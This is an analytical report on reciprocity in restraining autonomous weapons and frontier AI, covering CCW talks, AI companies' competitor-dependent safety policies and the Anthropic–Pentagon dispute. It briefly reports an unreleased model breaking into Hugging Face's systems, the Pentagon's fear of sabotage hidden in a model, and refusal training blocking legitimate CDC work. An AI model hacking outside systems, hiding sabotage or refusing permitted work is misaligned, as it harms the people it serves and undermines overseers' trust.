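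Russia accepts human control as an important constraint. In its submission, it calls for an operator or a higher-level control system to be able to intervene and shut a weapon down, but leaves the form of control to each state. It rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which it says has no general relation to law. In 2025 the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed a softer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The American delegation said the term was new and humanitarian law did not require it. Britain and Germany supported the phrase, so some governments with large arms industries can accept a common standard, at least in a text that does not yet bind them.

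The war in Ukraine also raises doubts about how much human control can achieve by itself. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes Russian drones whose operators steer them through a fibre-optic cable and can call off an attack at any moment. Russian forces have nevertheless used them to hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians in Ukraine in 2025 and injured 3,288, a 120 percent increase in casualties over 2024. A rule that keeps a person in control prevents some machine errors, but it does not stop that person from choosing an unlawful target.

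All three positions would let the states continue the programmes they care about. China's ban covers very few weapons, the American standard leaves much to the judgement of the Pentagon's own reviewers, and Russia wants no new rule. Meanwhile, the American programme is growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, before the experts in Geneva have to make their recommendation. Many of the unmanned systems it will promote may still leave targeting to people, so even a strict ban would affect only part of its work.

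### Fewer signatures at the military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits as a forum without the CCW's consensus rule. Each government decides whether to endorse the final document. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the results.

| Summit | Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
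|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35, later 40 | no | no |

Eighty-five countries attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain. The joint declaration contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. States would also share information on how they oversee their systems, but only "where consistent with national security". *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) lists Canada, Germany, France, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine among the main signatories.

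None of this was legally binding, and very little of it would have stopped a weapons programme, yet support fell. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. That fits the idea that states are more willing to sign texts that require little of them. But relations between the United States and its European allies had also worsened, and several delegates said that uncertainty about those relations had made some countries hesitate. With only three summits, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

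The Dutch defence minister's "prisoner's dilemma" fits the countries that signed rather poorly. The Netherlands signed, and so did Ukraine, which was at war with a larger power that attacked it with drones every day. Neither made its signature conditional on Russia's or China's. Testing weapons properly and knowing who commands them require little sacrifice and benefit an army whatever its rivals do, so these signatures are better evidence of parallel restraint. The minister seemed to see this himself, telling Reuters that Russian and Chinese progress made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

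The American and Chinese refusals are harder to attribute to reciprocity. Each country could have signed conditionally, or offered to sign if the other did, but neither is known to have tried. Major powers also seem to resist a rule from a wider group even when they accept its substance. The Pathways to Action left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, which an expert commission set up through the summits had recommended. RSIS points out that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The United States and China had affirmed human control over nuclear use in Lima a year earlier, but in a statement they wrote themselves, which gave other governments no say over their arsenals.

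### Humanitarian law and the Geneva Protocol

The United States and Russia call existing humanitarian law sufficient, and most of that law does not depend on reciprocity. A state may not execute captured soldiers even if its enemy does. The 1949 Geneva Conventions require their parties to respect them "in all circumstances" and prohibit reprisals against prisoners and the wounded. A state can often suspend a treaty that another party has seriously breached, but the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for humanitarian provisions that protect people.

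The reason is that these rules mainly protect people other than the governments that break them. A village keeps its protection even if its country's army has bombed another village. Some governments have resisted applying this principle everywhere. When Britain ratified a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, it reserved a limited right to retaliate if an enemy seriously and deliberately attacked British civilians. The wars in Morrow's study also suggest that armies often treat the law as conditional even when it is not.

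The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, but not making or storing them. Britain, France and other states attached reservations to the ban. They would observe it only towards other parties to the protocol, and would consider themselves free of it if an enemy used gas first. For those states, the ban became a promise not to use gas first, and they kept stocks so that they could retaliate.

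This arrangement worked reasonably well between equals. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas in the Second World War and did not use them against one another on the battlefield, though fear of retaliation was only one reason. The arrangement protected weaker countries poorly. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties, and Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. States eventually agreed on a stronger rule, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which prohibits making, possessing and using these weapons under any circumstances and has inspectors to check compliance.

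A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would fall somewhere between these models. Under the convention, when a party to a protocol fights a state outside it, the parties remain bound to one another. A member could therefore use the forbidden weapons against an outsider, unless the outsider accepted and followed the protocol. If Ukraine joined a protocol and Russia did not, the protocol would not restrain Ukraine in their war, though humanitarian law still would. The convention has no inspectorate, so members would mostly have to rely on their own intelligence to know whether an enemy that had joined was complying.

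### Which model fits autonomous weapons

A promise not to use autonomous weapons first would appeal to a military that fears being slower than its enemy, because each side could still develop the weapons, keep them ready, and use them if the other did. But the promise would be unstable because the parties could rarely tell who had broken it. Doctors can recognise injuries caused by gas, but a missile strike does not show whether a person approved it. An army could therefore mistake an ordinary attack for a breach, or falsely claim one, and both sides would then abandon the restraint.

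A country can keep poison gas ready by storing it in a bunker for years, but autonomous weapons need realistic training and frequent software updates to stay ready for war. Rivals would see this preparation and could not know whether it was for retaliation or a first strike. They might also have very little time to respond if changing a setting were enough to switch the weapons from human approval to automatic fire.

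An unconditional rule fits better where the danger is to civilians. If a weapon cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, an enemy's use of it does not justify releasing it over the enemy's farms. Commanders also have reason to avoid a weapon that might attack their own troops, so each side's self-interest could sustain a ban.

This reasoning is much weaker for weapons that fight other weapons. Suppose two fleets, far from any civilians, are defending themselves against swarms of drones. The people at risk are mostly combatants, whom the law allows an enemy to attack, and if only one fleet waited for human approval before firing, it could lose the battle. Few governments would accept a ban that bound them whatever their rivals did, and a ban that depended on rivals' compliance would be very hard to check.

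The most workable agreement would therefore combine a firm ban on some weapons with looser rules for others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, favours a version of this. A News reports that the ICRC wants a binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Militaries would lose little from the ban on unpredictable weapons. They would lose much more from a ban on targeting people, because an army could not send an autonomous drone against infantry even if the drone could reliably recognise them as enemy soldiers.

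Even an unconditional treaty can become conditional in practice, because states can leave it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel land mines binds its members whatever their enemies do, and Russia never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were withdrawing, citing the military threat from Russia. They had accepted the ban when Russia seemed less dangerous. Most members far from Russia stayed, which suggests that states care less about universal membership when they don't expect to fight a non-member.

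### Public support when rivals build the weapons

A democratic government that gave up autonomous weapons would also have to persuade voters to accept the risk. Early polls suggested this might be easy. In a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans for the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 percent opposed fully autonomous weapons and 26 percent supported them. But respondents were not told whether other countries were building the weapons.

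In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested whether context affected Americans' support for autonomous weapons. He ran two survey experiments that randomly gave respondents different versions of a scenario. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop the weapons when the scenario said that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when doing so would protect American troops.

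A 2018 survey by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found a similar change among about 2,000 adult internet users in the United States. Thirty percent said the country should develop AI for warfare, and 39 percent said it should not. When asked whether it should do so if adversaries were already developing it, 45 percent said yes and 25 percent said no. This is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than Horowitz's experiments, because Brookings did not randomly assign the two questions to different groups and "AI for warfare" could include logistics or intelligence work.

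In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later survey experiment with a large American sample, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that attitudes toward autonomous weapons also depended significantly on whether people thought they made more mistakes than weapons with human operators. Some opposition may therefore fade as the technology improves, even if no rival builds such weapons. Parallel restraint based on fear of accidents would weaken for the same reason.

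These results support the claim that restraint is conditional, but they do not show that voters would reject a treaty. A person who wants the United States to match Chinese weapons might still prefer an agreement under which neither country had them. A player in a prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes the same way. To find out how many people think this way, a survey would have to ask about a ban itself, and vary whether rivals had joined it and whether anyone could detect cheating.

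## AI companies' safety policies that depend on their competitors

The leading AI companies publish policies describing which dangers they test their models for and which safeguards they will apply. Each company writes its own policy and can amend it. Some policies contain a competitor clause, which ties the company's obligations to what rival developers do. This resembles an arms agreement with only one signatory, because the company announces how it will respond to its rivals but they promise nothing in return.

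A loosening clause lets a company weaken its safeguards when a rival's safeguards are weaker. A tightening clause commits the company to strengthen its safeguards, or to delay a model, when its rivals' safeguards are strong. OpenAI has the clearest loosening clause. Anthropic has relied mainly on tightening clauses since February 2026, and Google DeepMind's wording could support either kind.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

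In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Taken at face value, this commitment required the company to pause even if its competitors carried on.

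The original 2023 promise allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company had yet to rewrite, also allowed them in a much less extreme case. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them.

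Anthropic's rewritten policy, version 3, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others trained and released models without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

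Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. It may be replaced soon, because Anthropic was considering another update in November, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### What Anthropic does alone and what it recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that can automate AI research. Once AI can do this, Anthropic plans to run ambitious research projects on security, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish risk reports that outsiders review.

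Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the industry. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including its own staff, its chief executive and a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to these recommendations. It could complete all the work described in its own plans and still not reach the level of safety it recommends.

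A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, so developers need to secure the weights. Under one recommendation, Anthropic would set the required level of security according to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. This reciprocity could make safety cheaper, because developers inside the regime would not have to protect their weights from one another.

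The reasoning is that a rival already bound by strict safety rules would do less damage with a stolen model than a rival bound by none. But how far developers could relax their security depends on who stays outside. If every American developer joined and a hostile state did not, each developer would still need defences against that state's hackers, and those defences would probably stop its American competitors too. Developers could relax their security substantially only if the most capable attackers also joined. Even then, companies would still have a commercial motive to steal models, so they would have reason to keep some protection against each other.

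### Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's commitments related to competitors. It covers three situations, two of which can require a delay. Those two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic were eight months ahead and regarded any lead over three months as significant. If its rivals kept moving at the same pace, it might have to delay for up to five months. After that it could continue, even with the safety argument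 unfinished.

The second situation is closer to ordinary reciprocity. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk, then Anthropic must match or exceed those competitors' safety and delay its own models until it does. The obligation does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot show this.

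The third concerns individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it was worried about a close race in which at least one rival is reckless, but it made no commitment to delay in that situation. It has promised to delay only when it has time to spare or when everyone else is already being careful. The company can still choose to stop in such a race, and the appendix states that it would strongly consider doing so. The appendix does not offer a joint pause, which Anthropic addressed separately in June 2026.

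A rival's weak safeguards can also help Anthropic justify going ahead. The policy allows "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose. If the company relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. These conditions do not require Anthropic to stay safer than the rivals it cites.

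The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that, under the February change, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The policy's marginal-risk provision leaves Anthropic the option to continue in that case, but the policy does not make this a rule.

### Who decides when the appendix applies

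Anthropic judges for itself whether its models are highly capable. A model could qualify if it replaced all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and much of the speedup was plausibly due to automated research. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold advance. Doubling that pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold advance (9 × 9).

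Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant, even if progress would have been much slower without the tools. That is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also shows how much the commitments in Appendix A depend on a definition that the company can change.

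The question became practical in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's unpublished data and judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR used the company's private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

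On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, as Zinner notes, but they make it unclear whether Appendix A now applies. The appendix's first commitment covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the filing did not identify the future models or give a date.

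Even if such a model is imminent, Anthropic may not have the clear lead that the first commitment requires. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late November that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The second commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

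### OpenAI's loosening clause

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability before releasing it. For a "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's top leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

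The same version introduced a competitor clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement that accompanied the new version, sets four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has really changed the risks.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
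3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI also says in the framework that it will share information to support its claim to be more protective. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, which did not require the company to remain more protective than the careless rival. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and for the third condition it must estimate how much harm its weaker safeguards would add, given that the rival's system already exists.

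OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the framework by early December 2026. In May it published a separate document for compliance with Californian and European law, and OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training as still in progress. The company has since introduced safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release, but it has not presented them as a new Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 clause therefore seems to remain in force, although the rewrite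 could remove it.

### Google DeepMind and the three clauses compared

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. Google DeepMind warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list conditions for departing from its safeguards or promise to stay safer than its rivals.

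| Company | If it knows little about its rivals | What can change its obligations | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It keeps its own safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must remain more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | It follows its own plans | It has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals are demonstrably safe | Delays end when the lead is gone or it has matched its rivals |
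| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Whether other developers adopt similar measures | None stated |

If OpenAI and Anthropic both applied their rules honestly and knew almost nothing about their rivals, OpenAI's loosening clause would demand more restraint than Anthropic's tightening clause, even though a tightening clause sounds more responsible. OpenAI needs proof of a rival's weakness before it can relax its safeguards, so without that proof they should stay in place. Appendix A requires Anthropic to do more only if there is proof of its rivals' strength or of its own lead. Without either, Anthropic has only its own plans to follow. The loosening clause becomes dangerous when a company is confident but mistaken about its rivals.

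### How safeguards could fall by mistake

Suppose companies A and B each have safeguards that rate 10 on some scale. Each may loosen its safeguards as long as it believes they remain at least 1 point above the other's. The companies take turns reviewing their policies, and each underestimates the other's safeguards by 2 points.

| Turn | Company reviewing | Rival's true level | Level it sees | Its new level |
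|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | B | 7 | 5 | 6 |

After four turns, A is at 7 and B is at 6. Neither has deliberately undercut the other, and each can sincerely report that it stayed at least 1 point above its rival. In fact, every review left the company that made it 1 point below its rival. The error of 2 exceeds the safety margin of 1, so the level falls by 1 point with each review.

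With accurate measurement, A would see at the first review that B was at 10. The rule would let A loosen only if it stayed at 11 or above, so A, already at 10, could not loosen. Neither could B, and both would stay at 10. A wider margin would also work, because if each company had to stay 2 points above the level it saw, its measurement error would no longer let it loosen.

Accurate measurement prevents only the declines in safeguards that are caused by mistakes. If B's safeguards really were at 5, A could drop from 10 to 6 and still satisfy the rule. The decline would then stop, because B would not be allowed to go lower.

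A company could plausibly underestimate a competitor's safeguards. Outsiders hear about safeguards when they fail, while companies keep many of the working ones secret so that attackers cannot study them. A company that wants to release a model sooner also has a motive to think poorly of its competitors' precautions. Outside evaluators with access to both companies could reduce the error, although safeguards are difficult to test.

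OpenAI's other conditions offer some protection. A public announcement would give the rival a chance to correct a mistaken estimate before it responded. The requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk could also stop the fall in safeguards, but only if OpenAI measured each change against its original safeguards. Otherwise, four successive drops of 1 point might each look harmless, even though a single drop of 4 points would not.

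Under a tightening clause, the same error could leave Anthropic's own safeguards unchanged. If the company underestimated its rivals' safeguards by 2 points, it might wrongly conclude that it had nothing to match.

### The charge of a broken promise

Critics object more to Anthropic having made the earlier promise than to the logic of its change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke commitments people had relied on, making future trust and coordination harder among AI companies and between companies and governments. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change before having to act on it. In a second post, he calls version 3 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

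Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, advocated the change. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers that the company publish ambitious goals and try to reach them. This argument defends the new policy more than it answers the complaint, since people who relied on the old policy could not have known that the company would later regret it.

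A stronger defence is that the old promise was never credible. Stopping indefinitely while rivals advanced could have ruined the company, and by 2025 the policy expressly allowed weaker safeguards in that case. Anthropic had also revised inconvenient details before. In 2023 it committed to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for the fourth level.

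This defence is partly right, because a careful reader should have doubted that Anthropic would stop for long by itself. It is less convincing as an excuse, because a company that makes a promise it could not realistically keep has still misled the people who believed it. The old policy also led Anthropic to put its third-level safeguards in place, and Anthropic credits it with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own policies. The commitment seems to have worked while complying was manageable, but Anthropic withdrew it before it had to pause while a careless rival moved ahead.

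The history also affects how much rivals can rely on Appendix A. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. Japan, by contrast, had to give two years' notice before leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which gave the other powers time to start building warships. A competitor that strengthened its safeguards in the hope that Anthropic would match them could learn that the promise had changed only on the day it stopped applying.

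### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their most important work in 2026 without making the delays conditional on their competitors' actions. In August, OpenAI paused a form of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run of that type. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found that another model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

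Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment with human values, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead.

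These delays affected the companies' core programmes, so they are evidence against the claim that rivals restrain only work they can spare. They are also closer to parallel restraint than to reciprocity. A developer suffers much of the damage itself if its model breaks into other companies' systems or a foreign government steals its weights, so it has reason to fix the problem whatever its competitors do.

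A company can still accept a few weeks' delay alone much more easily than an open-ended halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants legislation to control the pace of the whole industry, which would bind Anthropic's American competitors too.

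## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon's terms of use

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, although the Pentagon could turn to competitors for a similar service. Anthropic's usage policy for the military had always prohibited both uses, but it was looser than the policy for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Neither side disputes these facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

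### The refusal and the penalties

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The term was the same for every supplier, but those without restrictions gave up nothing by accepting it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

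In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the two limits on different grounds. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and had offered to help make the technology more reliable. The limit on weapons might therefore have ended as models improved, but the limit on surveillance would not.

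Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. He refused the demand on 26 February and offered to help the military move to another supplier.

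The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

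The measures could have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement, according to evidence the government did not rebut in court. A supplier might accept losing one contract on principle, but these penalties made refusal far more expensive for Anthropic and for any rival thinking of refusing too.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: no use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's, and OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. But the contract language OpenAI published is looser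 than its red lines.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most lawful uses, with two prohibitions | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
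| Monitoring | Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude | OpenAI runs its own safeguards in the cloud, and its staff assist |

The largest difference concerns weapons. Because the Pentagon's 2023 directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, OpenAI's clause on human control adds little to what the Pentagon already required of itself. OpenAI relies more on supplying its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only supply is an obstacle for a drone that loses its radio link, but less clearly so for a system that chooses targets in a data centre and sends them to a connected weapon.

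OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. In the published text, the testing requirement cites the directive by its 2023 date, but the clause on human control does not name a version of any policy. The difference could matter because Trump told the Pentagon in June to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

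The two companies ended up closer together on surveillance. OpenAI's original wording ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added the ban on intentional surveillance, which covers the purchased data Amodei had singled out. OpenAI also said military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use its services.

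OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

### One refusal among several suppliers

OpenAI signed so quickly that the Pentagon had another supplier almost at once, but replacing Claude took longer. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran a month after Trump's order. In April, according to news reports cited in the court's order, the NSA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Claude was evidently hard to replace, but this gave Anthropic little power over the two uses it had refused, because the Pentagon could still look for another model for them.

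Anthropic's refusal may still have improved OpenAI's terms, because the clause on purchased data followed days of public argument about the use of such data. OpenAI says the addition clarifies principles the Pentagon already shared, so the influence is plausible but unproven.

In an open letter, employees at Google and OpenAI asked their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They wanted the leaders to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. More than 200 employees had signed by 27 February, while the Pentagon was still negotiating with both companies, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) later put the number at nearly 900. More than 100 Google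 employees separately asked for the same limits on Gemini, Google's model, according to The Decoder.

The signatories accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in", which they wrote could work only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece 2026). If each company prefers to refuse as long as the others do, knowing that the others will refuse could be enough to keep them all from signing. That knowledge would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company certain that its rivals would refuse could sign and win all the work.

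Suppose four companies could supply the service, and each has an 80 percent chance of holding out against the Pentagon. If they decide independently, the chance that all four hold out is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If seeing the others refuse raised each company's chance to 95 percent, the chance that all four hold out would rise to about 81 percent. The employees were trying to raise the odds this way, but could not commit their employers to anything.

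Equal terms would have protected Anthropic's limits only if every company had adopted those limits. OpenAI instead asked that its own terms, which allowed all lawful purposes, be open to every company. If Anthropic had accepted those terms, it might have escaped the penalties and kept most of its limit on surveillance, but it would have given up its ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

A united refusal by the companies would have been harder for the Pentagon to get around. The military might have had to spend months building a substitute or adapting an open-weight model. But the government could also have invoked the Defense Production Act against all of them, or punished the first one to refuse until the others gave in.

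### Contract, usage policy and training

A developer can write a limit into a contract, put it in a usage policy, or train the model to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI used all three methods to some extent, and the methods differ in what outsiders can see.

| Limit | What the customer can see | What a competitor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | All of its terms | Only the terms the parties publish |
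| Usage policy | The rules it has accepted | The public policy, but not necessarily a special military version |
| Training | The model's behaviour in tests, but not a readable rule | The behaviour of models it can use, but not of restricted military versions |

A contract gives both sides agreed wording. OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but a supplier must first learn of the breach. For the Pentagon, Anthropic's usage policy worked like a contract, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The company could not see the military's prompts or the risk scores that the military version of Claude recorded for them. OpenAI's wording was looser, but the company says it can check for violations because it runs its own safeguards in the cloud.

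Training a model to refuse certain tasks can enforce a limit even when the supplier cannot monitor how the model is used. Such training can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before using it, but tests cannot cover every situation that might arise in a war.

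The Pentagon at first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might hide sabotage in the next version. The California district court found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Still, the Pentagon had raised a real difficulty with limits imposed through training, which is that a customer cannot rule out every hidden behaviour by testing.

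### The court rulings

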